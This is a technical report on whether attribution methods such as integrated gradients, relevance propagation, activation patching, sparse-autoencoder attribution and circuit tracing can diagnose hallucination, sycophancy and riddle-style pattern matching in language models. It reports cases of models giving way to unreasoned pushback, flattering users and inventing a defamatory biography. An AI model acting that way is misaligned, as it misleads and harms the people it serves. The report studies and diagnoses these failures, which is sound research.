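# Whether attribution methods can debug hallucination, sycophancy and over-eager pattern matching in language models

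## What are these three failures, and what counts as debugging them?

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, predicting each from the text before it. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are right. Attribution methods assign shares of a model's output to words in the prompt, internal parts of the model or examples in its training data. Engineers hope to use these methods roughly as a programmer uses a debugger, to find what produced a wrong answer and fix it. How well this can work depends partly on the kind of wrong answer, and three kinds are common enough to have their own names.

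ChatGPT hallucinated when a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked it in August 2024 who he was. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the reply said he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen has no criminal record, though the reply got the age gap between his children roughly right. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (Smith, 2025) covers the complaint that followed.

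In a common form of sycophancy, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or another answer, and the model switches its answer. Earlier studies reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) found that chat models changed between 10% and 80% of their correct answers after this kind of objection, depending on the model and the wording.

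The last example, which illustrates what this report calls over-eager pattern matching, is a riddle. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, there is nothing to solve, since Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has answered the old riddle. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built thirty such pairs and found that all nine models they tried did worse on the altered versions.

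### Definitions, and where they run together

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the text the model received. A statement can meet only one of these conditions. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the prompt. Researchers call a conflict with the prompt an intrinsic hallucination, but they agree less about what "extrinsic" means. In work on summaries, it covers any statement that cannot be confirmed from the source, even a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to statements that contradict the training data or the outside world. Holmen's biography is extrinsic by either definition.

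*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who uses the term should specify what counts as true for the task, how much of that the model could see, and which source prevails when two conflict. In its opening example, a prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might mark the reply wrong, while one who studies general question answering might mark it right. The requirement is a little tedious but hard to reject, because researchers must establish that a reply is wrong before they can look for the cause of the error.

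Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that many measurements simply count agreement, even when the user is right. Its automated grader first labels the validity of the user's claim, then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Only a failure to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts against the model. A response can also be sycophantic when no fact is at stake. Under the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), the response must move toward a belief, assumption or self-image the user has expressed, and independent judgement must suffer, so warmth alone does not qualify.

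The word "sycophancy" also covers behaviours that may have little to do with one another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement, such as echoing a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5, from praise, such as telling the user how fantastic they are. It counts the echo as sycophantic only if the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, since otherwise the model may just be bad at arithmetic. Yao and colleagues instead distinguish deference to a claim placed before the question ("I think the answer is B") from capitulation, where the model has already answered and then gives way.

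Over-eager pattern matching happens when a model mistakes the question asked for a familiar one that resembles it, and answers the familiar one. Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models are not checking whether this particular question has a trick in it, even if expecting one is statistically sensible because riddle-like text on the internet nearly always has one. That seems right, but for debugging the more pressing gap, which they acknowledge, is that they do not know which features of a riddle trigger the error. It could be the cowboy, the closing "How is that possible?", or the near-verbatim wording of something famous.

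A single answer can belong to all three categories. In an example that Liu and colleagues constructed, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. A retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast. This answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. It is arguably also sycophantic, since it goes along with the user's mistaken assumption. It could count as pattern matching too, because questions of the form "What is the capital of" nearly always have an answer. Similarly, in the version of the riddle where the cowboy leaves on Monday, the answer that his horse is called Friday is also an unsupported assertion.

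*Epistemic Traps* (2026) goes further and argues that hallucination and sycophancy have the same formal structure. In both, the system fails to distinguish its real objective from a proxy that is easier to observe. Agreement stands in for honesty, and fluency or confidence for accuracy. But this argument is about incentives, and two failures that share an incentive could still depend on quite different parts of a network, which a debugger has to find.

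### The machinery

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a running state at every token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the state, computes something from it and adds the result back.

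Two kinds of component add to the running state. An attention head brings information from earlier positions to the current one, using weights that the model computes separately for each input. A word near the start of a prompt can therefore affect an answer hundreds of words later. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which the primer calls a feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Some researchers liken it to a memory in which a pattern in the running state triggers the addition of stored content.

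After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so the relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If the wrong token's logit exceeds the right one's by 1, the wrong token is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely; if it exceeds it by 3, about 20 times. This gap is called the logit difference, and many attribution methods are designed to explain it.

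Because the components all add to the same stream, the final scores are a sum. Setting aside a rescaling step,

logits = (starting token + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers) × output matrix.

Each term in the bracket contributes a definite amount to the gap between two tokens, so it makes sense to speak of shares. But the sum includes only direct contributions. A head in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, so a component with a tiny direct share may still matter a great deal.

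Training sets the numbers inside these components in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous corpus and becomes a base model. Kalai and colleagues argue that this stage produces errors even if the corpus contains none. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they expect a base model's hallucination rate to be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong.

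Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, typically by fine-tuning it on example answers and then optimising it toward responses that people or automated graders prefer. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations at this stage on how tests are scored. If a right answer scores one point and blanks and mistakes both score zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing.

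The training stage matters for sycophancy as well. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Giving in to a bare objection was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained one, so finding the origin of one behaviour does not establish the origin of the other.

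### Why behaviour leaves the cause open

Observing a model's behavior shows that it fails, and often when, but rarely why, because different internal causes can produce the same wrong answer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters. In one, the prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without any commas. The model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. Input attribution, which assigns each word of the prompt a share of the influence on the output, gave the word "commas" no weight against that comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word had a clear weight against it. On this reading, the small model neglected the instruction.

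The other case was a programming task to return the even digits between two numbers, given in either order. A correct loop has to start from the smaller number. The model started it from "a", the first number in the function's definition, and attribution put heavy weight on the earlier appearance of "(a". The suspected cause is that the model gave this fragment too much weight. Both errors are small, single-token slips, and the output alone doesn't show whether the model gave a word too little weight or too much.

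Missing knowledge is another possibility. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The obvious diagnosis is that the model had no reliable record of the date, but it may also have neglected the instruction, which had no visible effect. The two diagnoses call for different repairs. Supplying the date would fix this one question, while giving the instruction more weight might stop the model from guessing on others.

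Holmen's case is even less clear. He had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, which returned a number of false stories. Noyb, the digital rights group that filed his complaint, acknowledged to the BBC that those searches could have influenced the reply about his children. The earlier text may have steered the answer, or the model may have lacked information about an obscure private citizen and filled in a biography anyway. No one outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

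Sycophancy has a version of this problem, which Yao and colleagues express as arithmetic. The gap is the model's initial lead for its own answer over the user's suggestion, and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The model adopts the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a user's remark produces a push of 2 units in two models, one with a gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 3, only the first changes its answer. Counting changed answers would classify the first model as sycophantic and the second as robust, although the remark influenced both equally.

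### Four tests of a debugging claim

Attribution methods are meant to identify the missing cause of a failure. A claim to have found it must at least name a candidate precisely enough to be proved wrong. "The comma influenced the output and the word 'commas' did not" meets that standard, while "the model got confused" is too vague. Even a precise claim is still only a hypothesis about the model, however convincing the coloured map of word scores that comes with it. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how well an explanation matches what the model computed.

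Next, changing the named cause has to change the failure. Tan and colleagues masked the prompt tokens with the highest attribution scores and found that masking about two of them, on average, was enough to move the model off its wrong token. This is evidence that those tokens mattered, but it doesn't confirm a diagnosis. The model's new token may also be wrong. And in the comma case, the diagnosis was that another word had too little influence, which deleting words that favour the error cannot confirm. Testing that diagnosis would require increasing the neglected word's influence and seeing whether the comma disappears.

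The result must also hold for wordings and cases that were not used to find it. This is a demanding test for sycophancy, which varies with the phrasing. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without any content produced a sycophancy rate of 38.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B-it. All three models gave way more often when the user's opinion was spread over several rounds than when it came in one. A part of the network that explains agreement under one phrasing may not explain it under another. Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether their result extends beyond riddles.

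The hardest test is whether the repair leaves the model's other abilities intact and does better than simple alternatives such as a clearer prompt or more training. Each of the three failures has a useless fix that would score well on a narrow measure. A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. One that disputes everything is never sycophantic, which is why the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built has a separate category for inappropriate pushback against valid claims. A model that reads every question literally will answer the altered cowboy riddle correctly but fail the original.

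Simpler fixes that require no diagnosis are serious alternatives to attribution methods. OpenAI responded to Holmen's complaint by saying that ChatGPT had since gained online search, a change that doesn't depend on knowing why the old version invented a murder. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, switching from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions corrected most of the instruction-following errors collected from the small model, without any prior diagnosis.

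## How do attribution methods work?

An attribution method needs a number to explain. Nobody can attribute "the answer was wrong", only some quantity that the model computed, and for debugging the usual choice is the logit difference between the wrong token and the right one at the point where the answer went astray. Since the model's last step multiplies its final state by the output matrix, this gap has a simple form:

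gap = final state · (output vector of the wrong token − output vector of the right token)

A token's output vector is its column in the output matrix. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Influence functions, which trace an output to training examples, use different mathematics.

### Why this token and not that one?

Tan and colleagues attribute the difference between the wrong token's logit and the correct token's, because attributing the wrong token's logit alone can give most of the credit to text that supports both tokens equally. For example, the model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls" when it should have written "and". In an illustration with invented numbers, the finished phrase raises both tokens' logits by 4, while the request for Shakespearean style raises the comma's by another 2 and doesn't affect that of "and". Attributing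 the comma's logit alone gives the phrase 4 of the 6 units, even though it supports "and" just as strongly. In the difference between the two logits, the phrase's contributions cancel, leaving the 2 units from the style request.

Contrasting two tokens cancels whatever favors both equally, so the choice of tokens determines what the attribution can explain. When DeepSeek-V3 invented a birthday, an engineer could contrast the wrong day with the right one, but this would cancel whatever made the model offer a date at all. To study that, the engineer would have to contrast the first token of the date with the first token of "I don't know".

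To choose each pair of tokens, Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token at which an answer went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked them. Substituting the alternative token had to put the answer back on the correct path. They also required a gap of more than 1, because a change of numerical precision alone can shift a gap by about 0.5. When they tried three other alternatives in each of 12 cases, an average of 7.5 of the ten prompt tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same, so the result depends somewhat on the pair.

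### Dividing the gap among the words of the prompt

Gradient times input is the attribution method that needs the least compute. It is based on linear models, in which each input contributes its value times its coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. The gradient, or slope, measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers that represent each token. The software runs the model forward once on the prompt, then runs one backward pass to get the slope of the gap for every one of those numbers. It multiplies each number by its slope and adds up the products for each token. A positive total means that the token contributed towards the wrong output.

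A slope describes a function only near one point, which can be badly misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope at many points. The user picks a baseline to represent the absence of any input, and the software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averaging the slopes on the way:

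share of an input = (its value − its baseline value) × its average slope along the line

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the journey from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much the output changed. The shares always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing them exactly would take infinitely many steps, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 usually came within 5% of the exact total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires another gradient computation. For text, they set the baseline to all zeros. This doesn't correspond to any real sentence, but they defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small values.

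Attribution methods can agree on the total credit but divide it differently among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each of them half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. An engineer who sees a word given 100% of the credit on a word map might therefore have seen 50% with another reasonable method.

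Still, these methods have found real bugs. In the same paper, integrated gradients showed that a small question classifier treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a small case of over-eager pattern matching. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to a fault in how the network combined its inputs. Both networks were far simpler than a modern language model.

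Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes another route. It starts with the gap at the output and hands it back through the network one layer at a time, splitting it at each unit among the inputs that fed that unit. Say a unit added 2 from one input and 4 from another, and holds 3 units of relevance. Under a simple proportional rule it passes back 1 and 2. An input that fed several units collects relevance from all of them:

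relevance of i = sum, over every unit j that i fed, of the relevance passed from j to i

According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), LRP in its strict form conserves relevance, so the shares in every layer add up to the logit. Each type of layer needs its own rule. At an activation function, the non-linear step inside an MLP layer, an identity rule passes the relevance back unchanged. This matters where the function has levelled off, because its slope there is close to zero and gradient times input would pass back almost nothing.

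Attention layers are awkward because they multiply two things that both depend on the prompt, the attention weights and the content those weights carry. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to handle them, and Tan and colleagues adopted this version even though it relaxes strict conservation. The calculation is simpler than the description suggests. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as

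relevance = input × modified gradient

where the modification replaces the usual slopes at the non-linear, attention and normalisation steps. Software can therefore use an ordinary backward pass with a few altered rules, and *AttnLRP* puts the cost at about that of a single backward pass. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), which used an earlier form of LRP, the overhead stayed within ten times the original computation.

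Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because it can give different attributions to networks that produce the same output for every input. They constructed two tiny networks to show this. Integrated gradients gives such networks the same attributions because it depends only on the function a network computes. The objection is weaker when the aim is to repair a network than when it is solely to find which words mattered, since two networks that reach the same answer by different routes may well need different repairs.

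LRP did better than the plain gradient on actual failures. Tan and colleagues compared three methods in their masking test, on 60 failures. AttnLRP needed 1.7 masked tokens on average to move the model off its error, an alternative version of LRP needed 2.0, and the plain gradient needed 3.7 and failed in about 3% of cases. The comparison did not include integrated gradients, the main alternative to LRP.

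Masking can also serve as an attribution method. The engineer deletes or masks one word, runs the model again and records how far the gap moves. This needs no slopes and measures a real change in the output. But it takes one run per word, and the prompts that Tan and colleagues took from GAIA2, a test of AI agents, averaged 12,374 tokens. If a prompt states a false claim twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, so the method can miss the claim's influence. A text with a missing word may also be unlike anything in the training data, and some of the change may come from that oddity. Deletion and LRP can disagree, as the title of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) indicates.

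### Swapping states between two runs

Input attribution shows which words influenced the output, but not what the network did with them. Activation patching tests a part of the network by copying its value from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the procedure with two prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour of interest and a corrupted one that doesn't.

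To look for the source of deference to a user, an engineer might take a question whose correct answer is A. The clean prompt adds "I think the answer is A" and the corrupted prompt adds "I think the answer is B". Here it is convenient to measure the gap the other way round, as the logit of A minus the logit of B, so that higher is better. The engineer then

1. runs the clean prompt, saving every internal state and the gap;
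2. runs the corrupted prompt and records its gap;
3. runs the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one state with the saved clean one, and records the new gap.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, scores each swap by the share of the behaviour that it restores:

share restored = (patched gap − corrupted gap) / (clean gap − corrupted gap)

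If the clean gap is 3, the corrupted gap is −1 and the patched gap is 1, the swap restores 2 of the 4 units lost, or 50%. The letter-counting study kept only pairs in which the clean gap was positive and exceeded the corrupted gap by more than 0.5, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero.

Copying clean states into the corrupted run is called denoising. Noising does the reverse, copying corrupted states into the clean run to see what breaks. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing models that score responses, associates denoising with sufficiency and noising with necessity. If either of two attention heads can carry the right answer alone, restoring one repairs the corrupted run, but damaging one does nothing to the clean run, so an engineer who tried only noising could miss both. If the model needs both heads, damaging one breaks the clean run, but restoring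 one repairs nothing, so an engineer who tried only denoising could miss both.

When no second prompt is available, the engineer can ablate the part instead, replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Zeros are risky because they can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice of corruption method or measure could change the interpretation. It recommends symmetric token replacement, which swaps a key token for a similar one.

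Some failures have a suitable pair of prompts for patching, such as the cowboy who leaves on Friday and the cowboy who leaves on Monday, which differ by one word. A clean counterpart to Holmen's question about himself is much harder to identify. Tan and colleagues avoided patching partly because real failures often lack such a counterpart.

Patching is also slow. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, and the instruction-following prompts that Tan and colleagues used averaged 54 tokens. Swapping the state at every layer and position would take 28 × 54 = 1,512 runs for one pair of prompts, and testing separate heads would take more.

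### Estimating many swaps at once

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate based on slopes. The software runs both prompts, then makes one backward pass through the corrupted run to get the slope of the gap for every internal state. For each state,

estimated change in the gap = (clean state − corrupted state) · slope of the gap at the corrupted state

If a state is a single number, 5 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and the slope is 0.5, the estimated change is (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. This matches the patching example, where the gap went from −1 to 1. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for all 1,512 states. The method uses the same approximation as gradient times input, with the clean state in place of the input and the corrupted state as the baseline, and it is inaccurate for the same reason when the slope changes between the two states.

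### From states to features

Patching can show that a state matters without showing what it contains. Attention heads, whole layers and most individual neurons do many unrelated jobs, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split a layer's state into features. The encoder converts the state into a very long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's fixed direction and adds the results to rebuild the state. Training penalises poor reconstruction and too much activity. People or other language models then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

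Because the decoder adds up directions, and the network's final scores are themselves a sum, an engineer can calculate a feature's immediate contribution to the gap:

direct contribution = activation × (feature direction · (output vector of the wrong token − output vector of the right token))

If the feature has an activation of 3 and the product in the outer bracket is 0.5, the feature adds 1.5 units in favour of the wrong token. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, takes almost no extra compute after the forward pass and works well for features near the output that promote particular words. Like any measure of direct contribution, it leaves out the feature's effects through later layers.

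To include those indirect effects, the engineer could ablate the feature and run the rest of the network again. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically worked with SAEs of 2 million features at OpenAI. That was too many to ablate one by one, so they estimated the result of each ablation instead.

Their measure is the loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a completion. A lower loss means a more likely completion. Ablating a feature here means setting its activation to its average over a large range of prompts. If the feature had been helping to produce the completion, the loss should rise. The exact change is

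change in L = L(average) − L(activation)

For a small step, the change in any smooth function is about the slope times the length of the step. The step goes from the activation to the average, so

change in L ≈ gradient × (average − activation) = −gradient × (activation − average)

The gradient here is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing simplify the method slightly by measuring the activation along the same direction instead of running the SAE's encoder.

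Suppose a model flatters a user, and for one feature the gradient is −0.4, the activation is 3 and the average is 1. The estimate is −(−0.4) × (3 − 1) = 0.8. Ablating the feature should raise the loss by 0.8, which would make the flattering completion e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times less likely. A negative gradient means that increasing the feature's activation makes the completion more likely, so a positive estimate means that the feature helped produce the completion.

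A feature that supports the bad completion may also support a good one. For example, a feature for "second-person address" would support almost any reply to this user. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore calculate the score again for a completion of the same prompt without the bad behaviour, and subtract it from the first score. If the feature scores 0.8 for the bad completion and 0.3 for the good one, the difference is 0.5. This extends the contrast between two tokens to whole completions. They then average over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of completions to reduce the effect of any one prompt's quirks.

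The estimate assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the activation and the average. Suppose the loss falls by 0.8 as the feature rises from 1 to 2, and then stays flat because the response has saturated. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, even though setting the feature back to its average of 1 would raise the loss by 0.8. The estimate can also be too large. If the gradient is −0.4 between 2.5 and 3 but the loss is flat below 2.5, the estimate is still 0.8, while the true change is only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

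Integrated gradients corrects the estimate in both cases by averaging the slope over the whole step. In the saturated case, the slope is 0 from 3 down to 2 and −0.8 from 2 down to 1, so the average is −0.4 and the estimate is 0.8 again. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention this refinement and LRP, but used the simpler formula.

The formula multiplies a feature's negative gradient by the difference between its activation and its average activation. The gradient alone identifies features that *could* cause an output. A feature with a gradient of −2 would strongly promote flattery if someone turned it up, but if its activation is at its average of 1, its score is −(−2) × (1 − 1) = 0, because it was no more active than usual in this reply. The feature with a gradient of −0.4 scores higher because its activation was above average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing conclude that the gradient is better for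 choosing which features to steer with, and attribution is better for finding what *did* cause an output. They therefore advise applying attribution to completions that the model itself produced, because nothing in the model caused a text that somebody else wrote.

The method scores a feature's contribution to an output by comparing the feature's activation with its average. If post-training has left a feature active at the same high level on every prompt, it scores zero, even if removing it would stop the model from flattering people. The method is built to find what was different about one prompt, which may not be the whole cause of a habit like flattery. A high score is also only an estimate until someone changes the feature in the model and checks the output, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did by steering with the top-ranked features.

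### Building a graph with transcoders

Unlike a ranking of features, an attribution graph shows how features act on one another, at least for one prompt and one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known way to build one in *Circuit Tracing*. They worked at Anthropic and applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

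The MLP layers are the main obstacle. Their output is not a weighted sum of their input, so one feature's contribution to another across a layer has no fixed value. A transcoder gets around this by in effect substituting for the layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's *output* using sparse features that people can hope to name. An SAE also uses sparse features, but it reconstructs its own input.

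Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

feature activations at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder at k × residual stream at k)

predicted MLP output at layer k = sum, over layers j from 1 to k, of (decoder from j to k × feature activations at j)

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features. Letting features write to several layers shortens the graphs, because a model often repeats and strengthens the same signal in successive layers. When each layer had a separate transcoder, a graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into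 features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the original model takes.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers produces a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original in about half of a set of test cases. The set included only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy ones wouldn't inflate the figure. Half is far too low for debugging, so the researchers build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors as constants, and freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation step at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original's exactly, but this is true by construction and is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

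With everything else frozen, the effect of one feature on the next is linear, and the graph is well defined. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source to a target is

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

and a feature's input, before the threshold, is the sum of the edges that reach it. If three edges of 2, 1.5 and −0.5 arrive, the feature's input is 3. To find them, the software makes a backward pass from each target in turn.

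Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They first ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those arriving at each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is then the product of its edges. If a word supplies 50% of a feature's input and the feature supplies 40% of the output's, the path from word to output has a strength of 20%. With A standing for the table of all rescaled edges, a single formula adds up the paths of every length:

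total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by about 500. What remains can still contain hundreds of nodes, and a person has to label them and group those that play the same role.

The 18-layer model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The finished graph for this prompt had two main paths. One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other ran from features for Michael Jordan to features about basketball. If the paths are separate, blocking one should weaken the answer but leave the other path mostly intact. The researchers tested this in the original model and found roughly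 that result.

Not every intervention gives the predicted result. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that computed the last digit and another that computed the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added last digits of 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from last digits of 6 and 6, but it produced 91.

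Most of the computation happens before the first graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model, would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours. Each new model needs its own transcoder. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word.

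### Building a graph with relevance propagation

Tan and colleagues build their graphs using LRP, without training anything. Each node is the whole state at one layer and one token position. An initial backward pass computes each node's relevance to the gap between the wrong and right tokens. Each edge shows how much of a node's relevance came from one state in an earlier layer. To compute the edges into a node, the software multiplies the node's state by its stored gradient and sums the products. It then runs a backward pass from that sum to the earlier layer and computes the edge from each earlier state in the same way, as input times gradient.

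The simplest way to do this takes one backward pass for every token position in a layer. To save time, the software copies the prompt several times and traces a different target in each copy, because graphics processors can handle many copies in parallel. With 16 copies, the time for a 252-token prompt on Qwen3-0.6B fell from 1.26 seconds to 0.09. The benefit shrinks as prompts get longer. At 1,508 tokens, 8 copies cut the time from 6.23 seconds to 2.67, and 16 were slower than 8. The researchers then drop nodes with very little relevance, keep the strongest edges that together carry 85% of the relevance between each pair of layers, and discard anything that doesn't lead to the final state.

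These graphs take little enough compute to use on long prompts, but their nodes aren't labeled with what they represent. A node such as "layer 16, last position" shows where something happened, and the engineer has to infer what happened from the words that influenced it.

In one failure case, a prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B to suggest two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets, but to repeat the request word for word before answering. The model repeated the request correctly, but instead of opening a bracket for its first suggestion, it wrote "First", the word that came next in the prompt, as if it were still copying. The gap in favour of "First" was 5.25. Input attribution showed strong influences towards both outputs and no obvious fault. In the graph, relevance for the bracket jumped from 6.72 to 14.0 at layer 16, overtaking the relevance for "First". "First" then received large additions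 at layers 18, 20 and 23, while the bracket received two, at layers 22 and 24, and "First" finished higher. Testing whether those three additions caused the error would require reducing them in the running model and checking whether it opens the bracket.

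## How often do attributions explain a failure, and when do they mislead?

The prompt about tonic names was one of 926 failures that Tan and colleagues collected. For most of the others, they couldn't find a suitable pair of tokens to compare, so they didn't produce a word map or a graph.

The failures came from four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, MATH tests mathematics, EvalPlus tests programming, and GAIA2 gives an AI agent long tasks in simulated apps such as a calendar and a messaging service. Qwen3-4B produced the GAIA2 failures, and Qwen3-0.6B produced the rest. None of these benchmarks was designed to measure hallucination or sycophancy, but the failures are useful because nobody designed them to suit an attribution method. Tan and colleagues point out that earlier work relied mostly on short prompts and rigid templates.

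### Most failures have no usable pair of tokens

GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each proposed the token where an answer first went wrong. On IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, at least two of the four named the same token in 56% to 74% of cases and agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89%. Programs were the hardest to judge, and the researchers could not identify an error token in 43.3% of the EvalPlus failures.

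They then looked for a better token among the model's ten most likely choices, then among those of a larger Qwen3 model, and picked one by hand if necessary. On every benchmark except EvalPlus, the requirement that the substitute steer the model back toward a correct answer excluded more failures than any other requirement.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Average prompt length in tokens | Failures with a clean pair | Failures with no valid substitute |
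|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 54 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 116 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 169 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

These rates leave about 196 usable failures, or 21% of the total. Tan and colleagues think they could relax the requirement, but it reflects a limit on what a contrast between two tokens can explain. If an agent has chosen a bad plan, changing one token may not fix the plan. An invented birthday can be compared with the correct date, but Holmen's biography was wrong in sentence after sentence, and a flattering reply may contain no single word where it goes wrong.

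### What the word maps explained

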